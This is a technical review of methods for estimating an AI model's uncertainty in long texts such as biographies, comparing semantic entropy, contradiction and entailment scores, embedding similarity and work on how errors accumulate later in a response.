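Take three biographies that all begin "Rembrandt was born in Leiden in 1606." In one set, the second sentences give different facts, all of them true:

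- "He finished *The Night Watch* in 1642."
- "He married Saskia van Uylenburgh in 1634."
- "He became insolvent in 1656."

In another set, the second sentences give conflicting dates for one event, so at least two are false:

- "He finished *The Night Watch* in 1642."
- "He finished *The Night Watch* in 1639."
- "He finished *The Night Watch* in 1648."

Word overlap here is the number of distinct words that two biographies share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together.

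| | Different facts | Conflicting dates |
|---|---|---|
| False biographies | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Meaning groups | 3 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average word overlap | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Pairs that contradict each other | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Only the count of contradictions ranks the two sets correctly. Semantic entropy is at its maximum for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Word overlap reverses the order, because biographies that disagree about one date share nearly all their words.

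Comparing answers by meaning can fail in the same way on short answers when a question has several right ones, as the drop in PRR on such questions suggests. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) also illustrates the opposite error, in which a model looks fairly certain because most of its answers fall into one group, even though those answers are nonsense. The paper proposes estimating the probability that an answer is adequate, which doesn't require the answers to agree.

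Scores based on contradiction lost the least accuracy in the comparison of short and long answers, but checking only for contradictions can miss invented facts. If a model invents a different award for an obscure actor in each of three biographies, the biographies don't contradict one another. Zhang and colleagues base Luq on entailment for a similar reason, noting that responses can avoid contradiction and still be largely irrelevant to one another.

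A detail missing from the other samples may therefore be true or false. If the model has learned many facts about a person, the other samples may have had no room for the detail, but if it has learned very few, the detail may be an error that it generated only once. This could partly explain why Bouchard and colleagues found that entailment worked better on biographies and non-contradiction worked better on science and geography. Their science and geography subjects all had long Wikipedia articles, so there were many true facts to choose from.

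Another option is to keep the groups but merge any two texts that don't contradict each other. In the Rembrandt example, this gives one group for the different facts and three for the conflicting dates, which is what we want. But the rule doesn't produce consistent groups. Suppose biography A dates *The Night Watch* to 1642, B doesn't mention it, and C dates it to 1639. B is compatible with both A and C, but A and C contradict each other, so the grouping depends on which pair the program compares first. The rule also still separates two texts that agree on everything except one date.

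### Why long texts on one subject look alike

Zhang and colleagues report what seems to be the opposite problem. When they applied earlier methods to long texts, they found "unexpected high similarity across all response pairs". As examples, they show three biographies of each of two actors, all written by Yi-34B-Chat. The three for Chadwick Boseman mostly agree. Of the three for Jonathan Haagensen, one describes a Dane born in Copenhagen, two describe a Brazilian born in Rio de Janeiro, and each gives a different birth date. The earlier methods assigned low uncertainty to the biographies of both actors.

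Strict grouping would also fail here, even if the classifier made no mistakes. The Boseman samples list different films and disagree about the year of birth, so each would form its own group, just like the Haagensen samples. Both sets of biographies would therefore look inconsistent under strict grouping, whereas both look consistent under the other kind of method.

Embeddings make it easy to see how high similarity can arise. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. Many systems build a text's embedding by averaging over its parts, a step called pooling. Suppose two texts of $n$ sentences have $n - m$ sentences in common, and any two different sentences have a cosine of $\rho$. If each text's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, the cosine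 between the texts is

$$\cos = 1 - \frac{m(1-\rho)}{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, two different single-sentence texts have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two 20-sentence texts that differ in one sentence have a cosine similarity of 0.998, and two with no sentence in common still reach 0.952. The gap between identical texts and texts with no shared sentences therefore shrinks from 0.5 for one sentence to less than 0.05 for 20.

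The strict rule labels both pairs of 20-sentence texts "different", while cosine similarity scores both pairs as close to identical. Neither result depends much on whether the texts disagree about one thing or about everything, and a measure of uncertainty needs to distinguish those cases.

In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that averaging pulls embeddings together, and that the more varied a text's sentences are, the further its embedding lies from each of them. The proof is an idealization, because real systems encode a text as a whole. They tested it by joining sentences from scientific papers into ten-sentence texts and embedding them with bge-large, a widely used model. The more varied a text's sentences were, the greater their average distance from its embedding tended to be (rank correlation 0.88). A biography moves from childhood to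 career to awards, so its embedding should lie further from its sentences than that of a text of the same length about a single event.

Length alone can also raise similarity, depending on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With embeddings from DeBERTa-v3, a general-purpose language encoder, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which is trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, also trained to compare sentences, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend.

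High similarity between answers doesn't necessarily make the method fail, because ranking prompts by uncertainty requires only that the small remaining differences reflect the facts. Gao and colleagues note that embedding models differ widely in how tightly they pack sentences together but perform about equally well in practice. Zhang and colleagues computed their lexical similarity score with BERTScore, which relies on embeddings, and it still did well on biographies in their tests.

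Most of the remaining variation may come from something other than the facts. In the 20-sentence example, changing a sentence lowers the cosine by about 0.002. In the Reddit experiment, lengthening texts from 10 to 150 words raised the cosine by 0.064 with DeBERTa. If a model writes longer biographies of some people than of others, a score like this may mostly measure length.

Similarity can also be high because the samples really agree on something false. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that gets a person's profession wrong and writes much the same invented life story in every sample. Comparing the samples can't reveal this error.

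### Entailment classifiers on long input

Semantic entropy and Luq both depend on a classifier trained to judge entailment, mostly on pairs of short texts. Kuhn and colleagues measured high accuracy on short answers to questions, but this may not hold for biographies. Fan and colleagues say that entailment between long answers is hard to evaluate.

The available evidence on length is indirect. Zhang and colleagues thought long inputs might be limiting their classifier, so they tested a variant called Luq-Pair. It compares each sentence with every sentence of another response, rather than with the whole response, and keeps the highest entailment score. This strengthened the correlation with factual precision on all six models, by 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers credit the classifier's higher accuracy on shorter texts, but they didn't measure that accuracy. Keeping the highest score also changes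 the method, since one supporting sentence is then enough for a high score. Even if the whole gain came from shorter inputs, it is small, so input length may not be the main weakness of a method that already works sentence by sentence. The experiment didn't test the harder task of comparing two entire biographies.

Some classifiers can't take in two long texts at once, so *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) splits each response into overlapping chunks and uses the chunk that gives a sentence the most support. This works for a single sentence but wouldn't work for a whole biography, because the support for its claims may be scattered over several chunks.

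The neutral label causes another problem. Luo and colleagues report that the classifier labelled 40% to 70% of sentences neutral. Luq drops this label and computes a support score by dividing the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities. When both probabilities are small, a tiny difference between them can change the score substantially. If a classifier gives 0.97 to neutral, 0.02 to entailment and 0.01 to contradiction, the sentence gets a score of 0.67. Swapping the last two numbers lowers the score to 0.33.

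The classifier's probabilities also give little idea of which judgments are doubtful. Luo and colleagues found that on biographies these probabilities averaged above 0.95, even for neutral and contradiction labels.

A better classifier wouldn't fix the problem with strict grouping. Two accurate biographies that cover different facts don't entail each other, so even a perfect classifier would put them in separate groups.

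### Kernels, embeddings and themes

Several methods keep the idea of semantic entropy but replace its yes-or-no grouping. One is kernel entropy, which works from a table of graded similarities between the responses. The table is scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and the score is computed from its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, numbers that summarize how the similarities are distributed:

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

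Kernel entropy equals discrete semantic entropy when the responses fall into groups with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups. With ten responses, it is 2.30 if no two are alike, 0.50 if every pair has a similarity of 0.90, and 0.28 if every pair has a similarity of 0.95. Partial agreement therefore lowers the entropy, and two biographies don't have to match on every claim. But the result depends on how accurate the similarities are, and if they are high for every prompt, kernel entropy will be low for every prompt.

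*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) still groups responses by meaning, but uses embeddings instead of an entailment classifier. The method tries different numbers of groups, rejects any grouping in which the members of a group lie too far from its most central response, and chooses among the rest. The researchers tested four open models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, on five sets of short questions. The method had the best or equal best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Its margins over semantic entropy were often small, such as 0.801 compared with 0.784 for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, where the standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.03. The researchers also used labeled answers to tune the method's two settings for each model and question set, while semantic entropy has no such settings.

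The experiments limited answers to 50 tokens, and two features of the method would cause problems on longer ones. The limit on distance within a group averaged 0.11 for the Falcon 7B model. In the 20-sentence example, texts that differ in two sentences are only 0.10 apart, so they could share a group. The method also weights each response by its sequence probability without correcting for length. Two long texts whose summed log-probabilities are −100 and −106 get weights of 0.998 and 0.002. Even if they contradict each other throughout, the entropy is only 0.02. On long text, one response will often have nearly all the weight, and the score will be close to zero whatever the others contain.

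Luo and colleagues based their method, AGSC, on the observation that responses to an open prompt may focus on different themes, such as Einstein's research in one and his private life in another. AGSC checks each sentence of one response against the other responses. It keeps sentences with a clear label, splits some neutral ones into claims, and skips the other neutral ones. It then groups the sentences and claims into themes by their embeddings and gives more weight to larger themes. Luo and colleagues tested it on 500 biographies from each of three models, with five responses per person. The table gives Pearson correlations with factual precision, where −1 is best.

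| Score | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | – | −0.246 | −0.242 |
| Degree matrix | −0.329 | −0.197 | −0.193 |
| Lexical similarity | −0.438 | −0.262 | −0.258 |
| Kernel entropy | −0.501 | −0.305 | −0.295 |
| Luq | −0.548 | −0.328 | −0.322 |
| AGSC | −0.708 | −0.645 | −0.339 |

At face value, graded whole-text comparison improves a little on semantic entropy, and AGSC improves a lot on both for two of the three models. However, the baseline coefficients stay in fixed proportion to one another, which separate measurements shouldn't do. In each column, apart from rounding, lexical similarity's coefficient is 80% of Luq's, semantic entropy's is 75% and the degree matrix's is 60%. The same ratios hold for the rank correlations and for LongFact, a second set of prompts on 38 topics. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the degree matrix's coefficient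 ranged from 6% to 81% of Luq's, depending on the model. Until someone explains the pattern, these figures are poor evidence of how semantic entropy or kernel entropy performs on biographies.

The theme weights have a problem of their own. Let $U(h)$ be the uncertainty of sentence or claim $h$, and let $\gamma_{h,k}$ be the degree to which it belongs to theme $k$, with the degrees for each $h$ adding up to 1. The size of a theme is $M_k = \sum_h \gamma_{h,k}$. AGSC averages the uncertainty within each theme, then weights each theme by its share of the total size, which is the number of sentences and claims, $N$:

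$$\sum_k \frac{M_k}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{M_k}\sum_h \gamma_{h,k}\,U(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h U(h)\sum_k \gamma_{h,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h U(h)$$

In these formulas, the themes cancel out and leave a plain average, so removing them should change nothing. But Luo and colleagues report that removing them weakened the correlation for GPT-4.1-mini from −0.708 to −0.679 on biographies and from −0.370 to −0.204 on LongFact. Either their program does something the formulas leave out, or the reported effect has another cause.

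Themes could also be used to choose which sentences to compare. If a method compared sentences about a painter's birth only with other sentences about the painter's birth, a response that left out the painter's marriage would no longer seem to disagree with one that mentioned it. AGSC checks each sentence against the whole of every other response and uses the themes only for weighting.

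## Errors and confidence later in a text

Methods that score a biography sentence by sentence usually treat the first sentence and the twentieth alike. But the model writes the first with only the prompt before it, and the twentieth after hundreds of its own words, some of them false. Short answers don't have this problem because almost nothing precedes the fact. In a long text, the preceding words could make errors more common further on and change what a given uncertainty score means.

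### Correct claims first, wrong ones later

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured how cleanly a text divides into a correct part followed by an incorrect part. They prompted LLaMa2-70B, an open model from 2023, for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims with a version of FActScore. Number the claims of a text from 1 to $N$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the source supports claim $i$ and 0 if not. Splitting the text after claim $k$ gives

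$$D(k) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i + \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N} (1 - s_i)\right]$$

For a split at $k$, $D(k)$ is the average of the share of claims before the split that are supported and the share of claims after it that are unsupported. The drift score is the highest $D(k)$ over all splits that leave at least $m$ claims on each side, and the split with that score is the drift point. If 88% of the claims before the drift point are supported and 78% of those after it are unsupported, the drift score is 0.83.

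LLaMa2-70B averaged 0.78, and six other models, including GPT-4, scored between 0.77 and 0.79. Spataru and colleagues call this very high because they would expect about 0.5 from a text with no clear separation.

That baseline is too low, because picking the best split raises the score even when the claims are in random order. Suppose a text has 47 claims and 21 are true, which is about average for this model. If the first claim is true, a split right after it scores $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 26/46) = 0.78$, whatever the order of the rest. The six models' nearly equal drift scores are also a little suspicious, because their factual precision ranged from 25% to 54%.

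Requiring at least three claims on each side mostly fixes this problem. A random ordering of the same 47 claims then scores above 0.75 only about 10% of the time, whereas 45% of the real biographies did. Many of these texts therefore do put their true claims first, but the average of 0.78 exaggerates how strongly.

The researchers also ran a permutation test on the roughly 40% of biographies that scored 0.75 or more. They shuffled each biography's labels 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled version scored at least as high. The main text reports an average probability below 0.02, while the appendix reports less than 0.02% of shuffles, which is a hundred times smaller. Even with the larger figure, chance is an unlikely explanation for those scores, but this result doesn't apply to the other 60% of biographies.

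These biographies more often went wrong almost at once than after going well for a while, so "drift" is a somewhat misleading term. The drift point came within the first tenth of the claims in 37% of them, and fewer than 7% had ten true claims before the first false one. One biography correctly calls Steve Cummins a rugby league player, but the rest of the career it describes is made up.

Some of these early drift points may be noise, since a share computed from three or four claims varies a lot by chance. Drift points bunched at both ends of the texts, as they would if the claims were in random order. But the peak in the first tenth remained when the researchers required more claims on each side of a drift point, so it probably isn't all noise.

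### Longer biographies and three possible causes

LLaMa2-70B got more than half of its claims wrong, so its biographies may be a poor guide to those of better models. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Factual precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. Precision also fell in descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, but only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

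The labels came from the automatic checker BAFE. Random labeling errors wouldn't create a trend with length, but systematic ones could. Longer texts contain more obscure details, and a checker that can't find one online will mark it false even if it is true. This may explain part of the four-point drop.

In another of their experiments, precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. The error rate nearly tripled from the first sentence to the second and changed little after that. For GPT-4o, the position effect seems to be mainly that the first sentence is much more accurate than the rest.

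Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline: earlier errors cause later ones, a long preceding text makes the model less accurate, or the model runs out of facts it knows well. A model that has run out of well-known facts should be less certain about the next one, so a good uncertainty score would rise as errors became more common. But if errors cause further errors, the later ones may get low uncertainty scores because they fit what the model has already written.

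The researchers tested the first explanation by marking each claim 0 if supported and 1 if not, then measuring the correlation between each mark and later marks in the same text. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighboring claims and close to zero at longer distances.

They also changed the facts in the opening sentence. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there.

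| Opening sentence | Precision, first sentence | Precision, second sentence | Precision, all after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The altered opening barely affected the second sentence. The text as a whole after the opening was slightly more accurate than before and contained fewer claims, an average of 58.6, down from 60.4.

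The example shows a weakness of this test, because hardly anything else in a biography of Ford depends on his exact birth date. A false profession would be a much harder test, because the awards, employers and colleagues mentioned later would all have to fit it.

In the test of the second explanation, GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length about a person's early life, then a 200-word section about their career. Precision in the career section was 92.50% when the first section was about 100 words long and 92.26% when it was about 400. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose from 92.49% to 92.79%. A few hundred words of earlier text therefore made no real difference once the topic changed. This is also evidence against errors spreading from one topic to another, since the longer sections presumably contained more errors.

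The third experiment compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words divided equally between two topics, using the same topics in both conditions. Dividing the text raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. This is expected if the model uses the facts it knows best about each topic first. The low precision before the split is also consistent with this explanation, since few people's early lives are documented well enough to fill 400 words.

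Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of facts is the main cause. Their evidence favors this explanation, but the third experiment doesn't isolate it, because an early mistake can also affect more related claims when the model writes 400 words on one topic. All three tests used one model, whose precision never varied much, so they don't rule out stronger effects in models that make more mistakes.

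### The end of long summaries

Summaries are a useful comparison because the source text contains the facts, so the model can't run out of them in the same way. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had several models summarize Wikipedia texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries ranged from 200 words for the shortest sources to as many as 2,000 for the longest. The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts, split these into claims, and used an entailment classifier to score how well the source supported each claim. The table shows the scores averaged over the eight source lengths, with 1 meaning full support.

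| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Llama's summaries became less faithful as they went on, with the biggest drop at the end. Its summaries of scientific papers and government reports showed the same decline. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini had results closer to Llama's, but Mistral's summaries did not decline this way.

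The measure may exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the highest entailment score. A closing sentence that combines facts from several parts of the source could score low even if it is faithful, because no single piece entails it. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered toward the end, which suggests that endings aren't always hard to score, but those texts were different from the Wikipedia summaries in the table.

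The researchers looked for a possible cause in the models' attention weights. Llama put nearly four times as much weight on the last sentence of its summary as on the first or middle one, while Mistral's weights were about equal. The researchers suggest that Llama relies more on its own text and less on the source as it goes on, but a difference between two models can't establish this.

For sources of about 7,000 tokens, summarizing the source in chunks and then merging the results raised support in the last fifth of the summary from 0.64 to 0.75. Writing shorter passages may have helped, but the model also handled less source text at a time.

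### Whether errors compound

One error most clearly causes another when a model answers a question first and explains afterwards. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could therefore reject most of the false claims when asked about them separately, and had made them because the explanation had to fit the answer.

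These questions were designed to produce the effect, so they show that it exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary text. Few sentences in a biography have to justify an earlier one.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that the compounding of errors is common in ordinary long answers and gets worse as models grow. Chakrabarti estimates how the share of false claims changes from the beginning of a response to the end. The table gives results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of prompts for long factual answers. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

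| Model size (parameters) | False at the start | Relative increase by the end | False at the end | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The table shows a substantial decline in accuracy within each response, much larger than the one Zhao and colleagues found for GPT-4o. But the claim that bigger models are less reliable depends on measuring the increase in false claims relative to the starting rate. A model that starts with 63% of its claims false can't have a 153% increase, because the rate can't exceed 100%. In percentage points, the 4-billion-parameter model has the largest increase, and the biggest models have the fewest false claims at both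 the start and the end of a response.

Each error may make the next more likely. Across the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and the ratio rose with model size. Chakrabarti tried to control for topic difficulty by using only responses that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained.

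That control isn't enough, because pooling texts with different error rates is misleading here, as it is with AUROC. In the earlier example, 10% of the claims in biography A and 40% of those in biography B were false. Even if errors occurred independently at those rates, the chance of an error would be 34% after a false claim and 22% after a true one, a ratio of 1.55.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each claim with the average for its own text. They found a correlation of only 0.1, but when errors are rare, even a small correlation can mean a large relative difference. If 9.2% of claims are false and neighboring claims have a correlation of 0.1, about 18% of claims after a false one are false, compared with 8% after a true one. This ratio of 2.2 is higher than any of Chakrabarti's, so the two studies disagree less about neighboring claims than their conclusions suggest.

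Clusters of errors don't prove that one error leads to others, because splitting a text into claims can count one mistake several times. Spataru and colleagues cite a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea that calls the mixtape *Ignorant Art* her debut album. The program that split the text turned this mistake into three false claims: that she has a debut album called *Ignorant Art*, that *Ignorant Art* is a debut album, and that *Ignorant Art* is an album.

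Chakrabarti tested an intervention, which gives better evidence than a correlation. At each doubtful step, the method compared the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model, then lowered the probability of tokens where the gap was unusually large or small. This reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. Applying it only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. However, the adjustment uses the stronger model's probabilities, so it may work partly by supplying knowledge that the weaker model lacks.

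*From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which the researchers replaced a false fact in an answer with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The models were ALLaM-2-7B, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, though the last two contributed fewer than 20 answers each.

Replacing the error with a different false fact worked about as well as correcting it. With the false fact, 60.8% of continuations had no later error, compared with 54.6% with the correct fact, a difference well within chance. So the later errors didn't depend simply on whether the earlier fact was true. Perhaps the model associated its original mistake with particular false details, and any substitute made those details less likely. Nearly half of the answers still had later errors after the correction, so many errors occur without an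 earlier one causing them.

Some of the newest models seem to have the same weakness on more structured tasks. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices. Each long answer in these tasks has exactly one correct form, which removes any doubt about the labels. The study separated two effects by changing parts of the text a model had already produced. Errors in the earlier text made later errors more likely, and accuracy also fell as the answer grew longer, up to a limit.

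Here the accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered more than the accuracy of the part just before. In biographies, however, Zhao and colleagues found that only neighboring errors were related. One possible reason for the difference is that a model is likely to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes, while a few scattered ones, as in GPT-4o's biographies, have little effect.

*Lost in Stories* (2026) examined contradictions in long stories by models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, the original fact appeared 15% to 30% of the way through and the contradiction at 40% to 60%. A contradiction has to come after the fact it contradicts, and two points chosen at random in a story would average 33% and 67%. These contradictions therefore came rather early, so they are not evidence that errors become more common toward the end of long texts.

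In biographies, compounding errors probably don't cause most of the decline. GPT-4o's errors hardly spread beyond the next claim, and a change of topic seems to stop them. Compounding matters more when later claims elaborate on an earlier mistake, as when a model explains a wrong answer. Uncertainty scores are also least reliable in such passages.

### Why a false detail can look certain

A language model assigns high probability to text that fits what came before. This helps it write consistently, but the model does so whether the earlier text is true or false.

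One of three sampled biographies of the actor Jonathan Haagensen described him as a Dane born in Copenhagen, and the other two described him as a Brazilian born in Rio de Janeiro. Suppose the model gives Copenhagen a probability of one third and Rio two thirds. The table adds made-up probabilities for the nationality that follows the birthplace.

| Nationality | Before any birthplace | After "born in Copenhagen" | After "born in Rio de Janeiro" |
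|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Brazilian | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

If the biography begins by saying that Haagensen was born in Copenhagen, the false word "Danish" has a probability of 0.95, the same as the true word "Brazilian" would have had after Rio. A score based only on the probability of the nationality can't distinguish the false word from the true one. The model's uncertainty about Haagensen appears only in the probability of the birthplace.

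Methods that sample whole new biographies don't have this problem. Two of the three samples say Haagensen is Brazilian, so "Danish" looks doubtful however confidently the first biography states it. But if a method keeps the beginning of the text, which mentions Copenhagen, and resamples only the end, every new version will probably say "Danish" too.

Spataru and colleagues' results fit this account. Across 4,516 sentences from their biographies, token entropy and log-probability had little correlation with factual accuracy, while a score that compared each sentence with newly sampled biographies had a correlation of −0.41. Variation in wording could also explain much of this difference.

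The effect also occurs within a single name. If a model wrongly starts to write "Frans Hals" as the painter of *The Night Watch*, the first token may have a low probability, but after "Frans" the surname is almost certain. Snel and Oh measured this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), using RAGTruth, the collection in which annotators marked passages that the source didn't support. In tests on Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023, entropy separated the first token of a marked passage from unmarked tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, which is chance level.

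A typical marked passage had six to eight tokens. If the AUROC is 0.8 for the first of seven tokens and 0.52 for each of the others, the AUROC over all seven is only 0.56. This could be one reason averaging over the tokens of a claim works so poorly, even though claims are short.

The 0.8 for the first token may be too high, however, because the comparison, as with HalluEntity, includes many easy tokens, such as the second half of a true name. A stricter test would compare the beginnings of false names and dates with those of true ones. The result also varied greatly between responses.

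Short answers show a similar pattern. In *TRACE* (2026), Xu, Peng and colleagues found that among answers with the same average uncertainty, those with sharp local peaks in uncertainty were more often wrong. With Qwen2.5 7B on four question sets, entropy over the first few tokens had an average AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.669 for the last few.

Chakrabarti computed semantic entropy for false claims from four Qwen3 models. When false claims came in a run, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on those immediately after the first than on the first itself. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The later claims outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one across the four models, but by only about two to one for the largest.

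This result is consistent with earlier false claims making later ones look more certain, but the comparison includes only false claims. If semantic entropy drops just as much on true claims at the same point in a text, it could still rank the claims there correctly, with only its overall level being lower.

### Uncertainty levels that shift

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LoRU*, tested whether earlier text changes the uncertainty of the same answer. They used two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. For each question, they fixed the first answer as either correct or incorrect, and Llama 3.1 8B generated the second. They computed the average log-probability of that second answer twice, once after the earlier step and once after a direct question that contained the first answer.

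The second answer was more probable after the earlier step in 63.7% of 1,042 cases. The average log-probability rose by 0.30, which makes each token about 35% more probable. The increase did not differ reliably between correct and badly wrong first answers. Earlier text can therefore raise a model's confidence without making its answer better supported.

The size of the increase is less certain, because the model generated the second answer in the first of the two settings. A model tends to give an answer a higher probability in the setting where it generated that answer, even if neither setting makes it more confident overall. Generating half the answers from the direct question would have shown how much this matters.

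LoRU, the method they propose, replaces absolute uncertainty levels with local comparisons. It ranks each token's uncertainty $a_t$ against the $W$ tokens before it:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W}^{t-1}\left(\mathbb{1}[a_i < a_t] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}[a_i = a_t]\right)$$

With $W = 20$, a token gets a rank of 1 if it is more uncertain than all of the previous 20 tokens, and 0 if it is less uncertain than all of them. The same entropy can therefore rank high among tokens with low entropy and low among tokens with high entropy. The researchers kept the window short because they found that a token's uncertainty has little connection with that of tokens more than a few positions away. The ranks are used to select or weight tokens, but the final score is still calculated from the original uncertainties.

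The researchers tested three versions of the method on mathematics and multi-step factual questions. The best version in each setting beat the original score in 76.9% of the 65 settings, with an average relative gain in AUROC of 5.5%. Choosing the best version after seeing the results makes these results look better than they are. The researchers tried three versions with two of the five original scores, and two versions with each of the other three scores. If the versions and the original scores were equally good and differed only by chance, the best version would still beat the original about 70% of the time.

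A single version gives better evidence: taking the highest-ranked token from each stretch of 20 improved AUROC in 14 of 15 comparisons on one set of factual questions. Comparing uncertainty locally may therefore help on some tasks, but the experiments don't show whether it helps with biographies, because they scored only whether the final answer was right.

### One threshold for a whole text

Suppose a system flags every claim whose uncertainty score exceeds some threshold, and that this catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. In the opening sentences of GPT-4o's biographies, where about 3% of claims were false, only 15% of the flagged claims would be false. Later in the text, where about 9% of claims were false, 38% of the flagged claims would be. Of the unflagged claims, 1.3% would be false in the opening sentences and 4.3% later on. These differences would arise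 even though the threshold separates true from false claims equally well in both places.

This is fairly easy to correct if the error rate at each position is known. A drop in the scores of false claims is a bigger problem. Chakrabarti's average scores for the 8-billion-parameter model are 0.255 for the first false claim in a run and 0.167 for those after it. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, a threshold of 0.2 would flag 46% of the first false claims but only 30% of the later ones. Lowering the threshold for the whole text would flag more of both, but it would also flag more true claims.

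Spataru and colleagues tried something close to this. They stopped a biography when a sentence disagreed too much with newly sampled biographies, using either a fixed threshold or an increase relative to the first sentence. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the first sentence was already over the limit in many biographies, which left 272 of the 500 people with no text. Always keeping the first sentence with that threshold gave 16 claims per biography at 66% precision. The relative rule gave 18 claims at 65% or 13 at 68%, depending on the setting, so for a score based on new samples, it was not clearly better than a fixed threshold that exempted the first sentence.

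Confidence scores can also fail to rank the correct parts of a single text above the incorrect ones, and then no threshold will work well. Amit and colleagues found that token-based confidence often failed to separate correct from incorrect small units, such as single entries in a matrix, even when it worked better for whole lines. Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but made their confidence a worse guide to which parts were right. Newer models that reason by default may therefore make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to find.

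How far to trust a single threshold depends on how the score treats the model's earlier text. A single threshold is reasonable for scores that compare a claim with entirely new samples, if the system allows for the lower error rate at the beginning of the text. For scores based on token probabilities, it is reasonable only for claims that don't follow from earlier ones. In the Haagensen example, "Danish" has a probability of 0.95 after "Copenhagen" and would pass almost any threshold, but the chance that the model would write both is only 0.32. A system that flags the birthplace should also flag the nationality.

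## Rare people and subjects

A threshold that works on biographies of famous people may fail on those of obscure ones, because models make far more errors about people who rarely appear in their training data. This difference in error rates affects both how well an uncertainty score works in practice and how well it performs in tests.

### Precision and fame

Min and colleagues designed their 2023 test to cover people ranging from obscure to famous. They measured how well known each person was by the number of mentions in Wikipedia or views of the person's page, whichever was larger. They called people "very rare" if this number was below 100, "rare" from 100 to 1,000, and "very frequent" at 100,000 or more, with two classes between "rare" and "very frequent". They then sampled people evenly across the five classes and four regions of the world.

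ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. PerplexityAI's precision fell by half, even though it could search the web. Earlier studies of short questions found that search kept accuracy steady on rare subjects, so looking up one fact about an obscure person may be much easier than writing a whole biography.

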